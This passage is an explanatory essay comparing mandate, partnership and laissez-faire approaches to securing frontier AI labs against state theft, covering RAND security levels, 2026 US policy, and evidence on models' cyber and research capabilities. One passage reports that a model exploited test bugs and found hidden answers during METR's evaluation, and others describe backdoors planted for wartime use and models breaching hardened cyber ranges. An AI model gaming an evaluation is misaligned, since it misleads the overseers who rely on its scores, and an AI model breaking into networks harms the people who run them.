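# Why people disagree about who should secure AI labs: mandate, partnership or laissez-faire

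## The three positions and the questions that divide them

A frontier lab is a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the leading American examples. Lab security means keeping outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing, altering or sabotaging these models. US officials worry most about state attackers, which include intelligence services, military units and the groups that work for them. People in this debate agree that the models are valuable and that foreign states want to steal them, but they disagree about who should be responsible for stopping the theft.

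People take three positions on who should secure AI labs. Under a mandate, the government sets security requirements for frontier labs by law or binding order, checks that labs meet them and punishes those that don't. Under a partnership, the government offers labs intelligence, testing, staff vetting and standards, and each lab decides whether to take part. Under laissez-faire, labs choose their own security. Supporters of this position think either that labs have enough reason to protect themselves or that government intervention would do more harm than good.

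### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief who copies them avoids the expense of training, and the owner may not notice for some time because the originals are still there. Algorithmic secrets, the designs and training methods behind the weights, are worth less at first because the thief still has to train a model. But they may keep their value longer, since a stolen method can help with several future models, while stolen weights fall behind once the lab finishes its next model.

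The data centres, chips and code used for training matter too, as do the staff who run them. An intruder could do harm there without taking anything. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. This means preventing intruders from copying a model, changing it or stopping it from working.

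A state could save time in a race by copying a rival's model, or slow the rival down through sabotage. Tampering can benefit the state years later. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, gives the example of an adversary that plants a backdoor in an American system and leaves it unused until there is a war. How much these threats matter depends on whether a model is strategically decisive, meaning that it could change the balance of power between states and not only earn money or help criminals.

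Two kinds of leakage fall largely outside lab security. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone may download and modify, so no one needs to steal them. A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation uses the model's ordinary answers, so securing the weights does little to stop it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation carries over a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

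To compare levels of protection, most people in the field use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo and his co-authors introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level names the attacker a lab could withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who take whatever easy opportunity turns up.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state services.
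- SL5: plausibly, even the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Few people argue about the lower security levels, where companies have their own reasons to keep out criminals. The disagreement is over SL4 and SL5, where the attacker has a state's budget and patience. When Nevo wrote his essay, he judged that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them at SL5.

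### Mandate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the worry in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the labs were treating security as an afterthought and that no private company could hold off a determined state without the government's help. Later proposals start from much the same premises.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve over months. He would sort models into tiers based on traits such as autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and usefulness for both civilian and military ends. Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Developers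 in the middle tier would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new algorithms. For the top tier, he wants data centres that the government audits, a classification system that treats models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and federal clearances for staff.

The scheme rests on Arnold's comparison of labs that work towards advanced general intelligence to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs. Nobody lets the owner of a nuclear site decide how secure it should be. On this view, a company that underspends on security is risking something that belongs partly to everyone else, and the disclosure rules that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed as a compromise do not address the problem, because a lab can disclose a weakness without fixing it.

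The argument is strong if the comparison holds. Arnold offers better evidence of intent than of results. He cites the FBI's statement that it opened a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, a figure that covers far more than AI, and the indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google. He also cites a 2025 report in which the firm Gladstone AI said that some attacks could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Drawing on the same report, he writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to the labs' critical intellectual property, including model weights. That is an estimate, and he names no case of a state taking a frontier model's weights.

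The position has since gained advocates. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher urged Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision, which is the premise of a mandate. Their proposals centre on the president, who can act sooner than Congress.

### Partnership

Nevo agrees with the mandate camp that the market will not solve this alone, for two reasons. First, a lab bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its model. His example is the wartime backdoor, which does the company no harm in peacetime, so no profit-seeking board would pay much to find it. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not falls behind them. He points to the labs' own plans at the time of writing, such as Google DeepMind's plan to apply only SL2 to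 models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

He mostly asks the government to build things rather than to regulate. The National Security Agency (NSA) would share its techniques for auditing code with the labs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund ways to prove that software behaves as its designers intended. Federal agencies would help screen staff. After some pilot projects, the Defense or Energy Department would lead the construction of SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems as a foreign intelligence service would, through hacking, physical break-ins and attempts to trick staff.

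Nevo calls the goal "optionality", meaning that the tools should exist before anyone needs them, so that the country can raise its defences quickly if a model turns out to matter for national security. This seems to me the best argument for partnership, because requiring a level of protection isn't useful when nobody yet knows how to provide it.

If competition keeps labs from spending on security now, it may also keep them from adopting the government's tools later, at least where the tools slow research down. Nevo's partnership leaves room for a mandate. He writes that adoption could be "required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily" according to need, and in his quarterly exercises the government would mandate rapid repair of critical flaws.

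Meserole's testimony is closer to partnership as it already operates. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and many developers also have voluntary channels to the government. Meserole wants officials to strengthen those channels before creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. He also asks for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, which is a real obstacle if the firms sharing information are also competitors. He told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, so his testimony does not establish that he opposes a mandate.

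### Laissez-faire

President Donald Trump is the most prominent proponent of this position. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters on 29 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. That day he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its opening principle is a compact statement of laissez-faire: "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

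Two arguments support the laissez-faire position. The first is that labs already have an incentive to protect their weights, which are among the most valuable things they own and would go to a competitor if stolen. Arnold, who rejects the position, fairly summarises it as the view that firms already want to avoid both technical catastrophe and Chinese domination, and that export controls also slow China down. Someone who accepts this sees no need for the government to do more.

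The other argument is that even if labs underspend on security, the government should stay out because regulation would do harm. On this view, a lead in AI comes from speed, and compliance takes time from every lab every year, while theft is only a possibility. In May 2026, Trump said he had cancelled the signing of an earlier order on AI because he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China, SecurityWeek reported. Nevo, who advocates regulation, acknowledges a trade-off between moving fast and being secure.

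The accord and Trump's remarks are about AI rules in general, so readers have to infer how they apply to theft by a foreign intelligence service. That inference is weakest for the incentive argument, because a company will spend no more on protecting its property than the property is worth *to the company*, and in Nevo's backdoor example the loss falls on someone else. This objection doesn't affect the harm argument. Signing the accord also doesn't necessarily mean supporting laissez-faire, since one of the six signers, Amodei, had asked for mandatory transparency the year before.

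### RAND's four approaches

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) offer a scale for placing these positions. They drew on interviews and studies of seven existing compliance regimes (bodies that set security requirements, check that firms meet them and enforce them) to design three regimes for AI developers, then added a fourth approach without a regime. The table gives their ratings. They scored each approach on how well it "minimizes industry burden", so a low score meant a heavy burden. The last column shows the burden itself instead of that score.

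| Approach | Who runs it | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under an act of Congress | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, through federal purchasing rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | An industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
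| Self-regulation and public-private collaboration | Each firm, with help from government if it wants it | Low | Low | Light |

Under a mandate, the government would enforce security standards. Developers of high-risk models would register those models, submit security plans and accept inspections, and government teams would test their security by trying to break in. A lab that fell short would face a corrective plan, then rising penalties, then suspension of its operations. Mitch and colleagues think this approach has the most potential against state attackers.

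Neither of the two middle approaches fits neatly into any of the three positions. Authorisation for federal use binds only companies that want to sell to the government, and a lab could avoid it by giving up those contracts. Certification by an industry consortium is voluntary, but companies that join must follow its rules. A supporter of laissez-faire could accept this because the companies write the rules, yet it includes audits and public expulsion, which make it stricter than most partnerships. Somebody who finds a mandate too strict and a partnership too weak could consider either approach.

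The scale doesn't help with the fourth approach, which combines self-regulation and government collaboration under a single security rating, "low". The debate treats these as separate positions, laissez-faire and partnership. A lab that chooses its own security measures and never speaks to the NSA therefore gets the same rating as a lab with government red teams, vetted staff and a secure data centre partly funded by taxpayers. Mitch and colleagues do allow that collaboration could strengthen protection in targeted areas. Nevo and a supporter of laissez-faire would argue about how much protection it would add, and the ratings cannot settle that.

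The ratings are also judgements about proposed designs, since none of the regimes yet exists for AI labs. The "high" rating for a mandate depends on the regulator having the skill and resources to run it. Mitch and colleagues say that the choice should depend mainly on the rationale for having a regime, how much risk AI poses and whether market incentives are enough to contain it. Strict government standards may be warranted if decision-makers expect catastrophic harm, but lighter measures may be enough if they expect less. This is sensible, and it means that readers need to answer those questions before they can use the table to choose a regime.

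### Where US policy stands in December 2026

American policy is voluntary, and most of it is not about lab security. The main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had rejected a broader draft on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

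In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump directed agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The resulting framework is unpublished, and a coalition wrote to Trump in September asking him to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026).

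One clause of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on the order, but Congress can still pass one, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. An analysis in National Law Review (2026) overstates the clause by calling it an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing. The administration has not always kept to voluntary means either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

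More important for this subject, the order covers testing models before release but sets no security standard for the labs that build them. Testing shows what a model can do, but it doesn't control who can get access to it, so a model can pass every government test and still be stolen. The tests also come shortly before release, whereas a thief can strike during the months of training, and testing a finished model doesn't protect the methods used to produce it. Testing can even add to the risk, because the Congressional Research Service notes that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems creates another target, though the order does require protections for models in the government's hands.

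A single paragraph of NSPM-11, which Trump issued three days after the order, covers lab security itself. It gives the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until about 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. The White House list of possible help is close to Nevo's: threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, personnel vetting, research that companies cannot undertake alone, and better physical and digital protection for data centres. This is pure partnership, because the paragraph places no duty on companies that are unwilling.

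In the accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* makes clear that it creates no regulatory requirement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Nobody can enforce the accord, and its controls address the models' behaviour rather than lab security. The companies undertake that their models will not hack into other people's systems, but the published terms contain no specific commitment to stop other people from stealing the models.

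Congress may change this. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), though Trump keeps his veto. The bills already in circulation tend to focus on model safety. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems shut down, and the FRONTIER Act covers risk disclosure, audits and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, with compulsory testing and outside evaluators (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A lab could probably meet most of these requirements even if it guarded its model weights poorly.

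### Cruxes, and the order in which to take them

A crux is a claim that someone's position depends on. To test whether a claim is a crux, we can suppose it is false and ask whether the person would still want the same policy. For example, Arnold's essay describes a $20,000 attack. That price is not a crux, because he would surely still want military-grade security if the attack cost $2 million, which a state can pay. His position does depend on the claim that frontier models will become dangerous enough to leave his lowest tier, because his own scheme would leave them unregulated if they never did.

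A crux is only worth arguing over if the other side denies it. For example, the case for a mandate may depend on the claim that foreign states want American models, but supporters of laissez-faire believe that too.

The positions also differ in how many claims each needs to be true. The case for a mandate needs all four of its claims: that a stolen model would matter, that labs will not protect it adequately unless the government compels them, that the government can do the job, and that a mandate would do less harm than it prevents. Laissez-faire needs only one of its two arguments. Someone who holds both can give up the incentive argument and still support laissez-faire, which may be why so many exchanges about market failure persuade nobody. Partnership needs government help to be worth having, and it needs either enough labs to accept that help freely or compulsion to be worse than the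 gaps left by labs that refuse.

The questions below follow from this, and their order matters. The first answer determines how much protection is worthwhile, the second determines whether labs need the government, and the rest determine the drawbacks of government involvement.

1. How soon could a stolen model shift the balance between states? Someone who answers "not for decades" has little reason to accept a heavy burden now.
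2. Can a private company keep out a state intelligence service? If it can, and will, the case for a mandate is over.
3. Is the government competent to set and enforce security? A bad standard could cost labs time and still let the spies in.
4. Would the government keep to security once it had the power? An inspector with the right to close a lab has influence over much else that the lab does.
5. What is openness worth, and how much of it would security take away? Open weights and published research are the obvious candidates.
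6. Would the burden fall evenly on competitors? A rule that a giant can absorb may finish a smaller rival.

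## How soon a stolen model could shift the balance between states

How much a theft matters depends on how powerful the stolen model is and on how long the thief would otherwise have taken to get one as good. A thief who steals a very powerful model gains little if he was about to build an equally powerful one. Most of the public argument is about how powerful the models are.

There is no agreed test for when a model becomes strategically decisive. A model could become decisive by giving a state an advantage in cyberattacks, helping it develop weapons, or speeding up its AI research until its next models are far ahead of everyone else's. The evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for the other two.

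### Cyberattack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In a range called The Last Ones, an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a company's network. Human experts would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, and in 3 of 10 on a second range that no model had solved before. These were easy targets, though, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* noted in April that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

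That limit lasted less than eight months. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range so far, which imitates a company with sensitive commercial research. The designers had not planted any way in. The models started with a network connection but no account, and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled password that an attacker can often use in place of the real one) for the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve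 it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI attached many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do but a good one for a thief, who could train the safeguards out of stolen weights. The other caveats do weaken the result. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main security features for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security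 team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out that China's hackers had already breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies without a stolen frontier model. A stolen model would mostly give an intelligence service more labour. At $168 a run, ten thousand attempts would cost less than $2 million, and the number of skilled operators would no longer limit how many targets the service could attack at once. But the United States would still have its own copy, which defenders can use to find and fix the same weaknesses, so the thief's advantage would be greatest before they do.

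The capability may also be less special than its developer claims. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the evidence on Mythos Preview, including the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. The December result makes it hard to argue that the abilities themselves are hype. But when competing labs reach the same level within months, a foreign lab may not be far behind, so a thief would gain less.

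### Weapons development

There is little public evidence on weapons, and little of it concerns states. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability and "Critical", its top rating, for cyber. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a High rating in biology and chemistry meant that a model could help novices create known threats. Such help matters a great deal for terrorism, but less to a large state, which already employs people who know how to make these weapons.

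A stolen model would probably reach weapons engineers. The Chinese military already uses American open models, and The Cipher Brief expects it to use stolen ones too. But the engineers would still have to obtain materials, build prototypes, test them and set up production. If a model cut a year of design work from a ten-year programme, the balance between states would shift slowly, and the other side would have time to respond.

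### Automated AI research

Faster AI research could matter most of the three, because it would produce better models, which would improve hacking and weapons design. It is also the hardest to measure.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, rates them by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this continued for a year, models could finish tasks about ten times longer.

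The measurements have serious limits. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests and found hidden answers more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Its score therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. Models also do much worse on tasks that can't be graded automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

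OpenAI's figures for its own work are lower. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

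In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He acknowledges that some of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since an expert in the field might finish them up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses as its standard. Even a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times.

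Success rates on tasks don't measure how much faster a lab as a whole is moving, and estimates of that speed-up have risen quickly. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report stated this with less certainty, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR staff then spent eleven weeks inside the company and concluded, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

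So Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling is out of date, although the newer estimate is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warned that its index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the improvement, or understate it if automation speeds up further (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, and he cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a lab can spend more on other things.

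None of this yet amounts to a decisive model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Cyberattack will probably be the first capability to matter to states. An attack either works or it doesn't, so developers can train a model by rewarding success. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

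### Forecasts, and the pace of adoption

People who extrapolate these trends expect decisive models soon. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In its fast version, as Naam describes it, models would by now complete coding tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. AI has fallen behind that path on task length, and the group has since revised its forecasts, but AI may be ahead on research speed. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, and that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

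Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They answered in 2023, before any of the models discussed here came out, so they might well give earlier dates now.

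These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The researchers were forecasting when machines would beat people at everything, but a model could hack into foreign ministries long before it could replace a good lawyer. Someone can therefore accept the 2047 date and still worry about a model being stolen in 2027.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the effects of AI depend on both how fast its abilities improve and how fast people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption takes decades. Armies and factories have to redesign their procedures, retrain staff and learn when to trust a new system. A state that steals a model faces the same delays, so if its army needs five years to put the model to use, getting it a few months sooner is worth very little.

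The argument is strong for the economy and for most military uses. It is much weaker for hacking and AI research, the uses that worry security officials most. A single team in an intelligence service can start using a model for hacking within days, and AI labs adopt new models faster than anyone else. OpenAI reported that its median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose 62% between September and October.

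### What a thief gains

Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, which takes chips. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that weights can fill terabytes but that copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. Using them on a large scale is harder, because each running copy occupies chips that could be used for something else.

How many chips a thief needs depends on what he wants to do with the model. A run against AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A thousand people working at the median rate would use $2.4 million worth a day, not counting experiments or training new models. A thief's costs would differ from list prices, partly because he would avoid the seller's profit, but research would still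 take far more computing power than hacking. American export controls restrict the chips China can buy, and a state short of chips could run a hacking campaign with a stolen model long before it could run a research programme.

A thief with too few chips can reduce this problem through distillation. The Cipher Brief describes how a Chinese developer could use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones that need fewer chips, much as DeepSeek transferred reasoning abilities from its large R1 model to small ones. The smaller models would probably be less capable than the stolen one.

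A stolen model also loses value as its developer trains newer ones. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, so a thief who took the July model would soon have been two models behind. States would have less reason to steal a model once they could download one with similar abilities for free. According to Help Net Security, Haigh at the NCSC cited AISI reporting that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and he expected open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027.

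An earlier estimate, which The Cipher Brief cited in 2025, put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI. The two figures do not show that the gap has narrowed, because one compares countries and the other compares open models with closed ones. Neither measures exactly how long a thief would otherwise have had to wait for a comparable model. A foreign lab may have better models than it publishes, which would make the wait shorter. American labs also keep unreleased models that may be well ahead of their public ones, and a thief who took one of those would gain more.

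A stolen model's loss of value over time also matters less if the thief can come back. An intruder who stays in a lab's network can copy each new model as it appears, so his advantage lasts as long as his access. Methods may also be worth stealing, and may stay useful for longer than weights. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

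### A worked example

Suppose a lab finishes a model today and a foreign state steals it a month later. If the state would have matched the model on its own four months from today, the theft saves it three months. If the model also doubles research speed, the state can use those three months to do work that would have taken it six, which puts it another three months ahead.

The table continues the example, showing how much research each party has done beyond the stolen model, in months of work at the old pace. The figures are based on the assumption that the model doubles the research speed of anyone who has it or an equivalent model, including the lab that built it.

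| Months after the lab finishes the model | The lab | The state, with the stolen model | The same state, without the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Has not matched the model |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 | 6 |

By month four, the theft has put the state six months of work ahead of where it would have been. But this saves the state only three months of calendar time, because without the theft it would have built its own equivalent in month four, worked at double speed from then on, and reached the twelve months of work in the table at month ten instead of month seven. The theft also cuts the lab's lead over the state from four months to one.

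The example assumes that the state has enough chips both to run the model widely and to carry out the experiments it suggests. Without them, the state loses the second three months and keeps only a three-month head start in uses that need few copies, such as hacking. The example also assumes that the state's engineers get the model working at once, that they can use it as well as its makers do, and that nobody discovers the theft and responds. If setup takes a month, each three-month gain falls to two months.

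The doubling, which adds three months, is the least certain number. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.3, which would add about one month, to 3, which would add six. Even these figures overstate AI's effect, since METR does not attribute all of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

How much a three-month head start matters depends on how quickly models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, never broke into Zero Energy, but two of its successors did before the end of the year. When models improve that quickly, a short head start can let a state do something that a rival cannot yet do or defend against. If progress slowed to the pace of ordinary software, a three-month gain would give a state little reason to steal a model. People who forecast fast progress therefore have reason to consider a theft more serious, even if the thief still gains only three months.

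### Acting before there is proof

Arnold's argument against waiting for proof depends on how long secure facilities take to build. Suppose the strongest protections take three years, roughly in line with a draft SL5 standard's target of 2028 or 2029. A government that starts now would be ready at the end of 2029, or at the end of 2030 if it first waits a year for better evidence. The wait does harm only if, during 2030, a state steals a decisive model that the protections would have kept safe.

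Suppose such a theft would do $1 trillion of harm, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the chance of it during that year is 10%, the expected loss from waiting is $100 billion, more than the tens of billions Nevo estimated for secure data centres. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, and it may be cheaper to wait and see whether the buildings are necessary.

The case for starting to build facilities now is strongest for someone who expects decisive models at around the time the buildings would open. An earlier forecast can weaken that case. If decisive models arrive in 2027, a facility that opens in 2029 will be too late to protect the first of them, and the government should put more effort into measures that work within weeks, such as reducing the number of people who can read the weights.

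Opponents reply that rules written early may address the wrong threat and still stay in force. Congress could require costly protection for weights, then find a few years later that rivals were catching up through distillation or stolen methods. Repeal would be difficult by then, because labs would have built their operations around the rules and a regulator would have staff to enforce them. AISI's experience with the Zero Energy range supports both sides. Its experts expected models to take much longer to beat the range than they did, which suggests that waiting for clear warning is dangerous. But a law that used the range to define a dangerous model would have needed rewriting almost immediately.

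Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose a way to act under this kind of uncertainty. They discuss automated AI research in general, but two of their criteria also suit lab security. A policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Research on secure hardware meets both criteria, because it also protects labs against criminals, while a new agency with the power to close labs would probably meet neither.

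The lead-time argument therefore supports early construction and research more strongly than early compulsion. It still gives a mandate some support, because passing a law and hiring competent inspectors also take time. Supporters of a mandate could answer much of the reply with a law that applies only once a model passes a capability threshold. The law could stop applying once open models can do the same things, since guarding a model's weights at great expense makes little sense when anyone can download an equally capable model.

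### Which position each answer favours

Someone who expects no decisive model for decades, or who thinks slow adoption will limit its effects, has good reason to prefer laissez-faire. Labs will still want to keep out criminals and competitors, and governments will have time to add rules later. This case is weakest for cyberattacks, because models are gaining the relevant abilities now and adoption is quick.

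Someone who expects powerful models soon but thinks a thief would gain only a few months should lean towards partnership. On this view, a lab only has to delay the theft until the state could have built the model itself, which means holding out for four months in the worked example. Government intelligence and testing could help the lab do that without the expense of a full compliance regime.

The case for a mandate is strongest if models will soon greatly speed up research, and if a thief has the chips to exploit them and can steal each new one. A few months' gain could then decide which state leads, and a single lab that refused help with security could cost its country the lead. Even so, a mandate is only worth having if labs cannot or will not protect their models well enough by themselves.

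## Whether a private company can keep out a state intelligence service

Whether a lab can keep out a state intelligence service depends on how badly the state wants its model. The service may probe thousands of companies for an easy way in, or it may assign a large team to spend several years trying to get into one. A lab that can stop the first kind of attack may have little chance against the second.

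### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the resources and skills behind each operation. The same intelligence service can fall into the fourth class when it runs a routine operation and the fifth when it makes one target a top priority.

RAND then listed 38 ways of reaching a model's weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. It used their answers to help decide which protections belong at each security level. For example, if only states can realistically use a method, the defence against it first appears at SL4 or SL5. Each level also includes everything required at lower levels.

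| Level | Attackers a lab should withstand | Examples of what the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Use multifactor login, access logs and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Keep weights on servers and off laptops, guard the data centres, pay outsiders to test security |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees | Let few people use the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard; run an insider-threat programme; build two independent layers of security |
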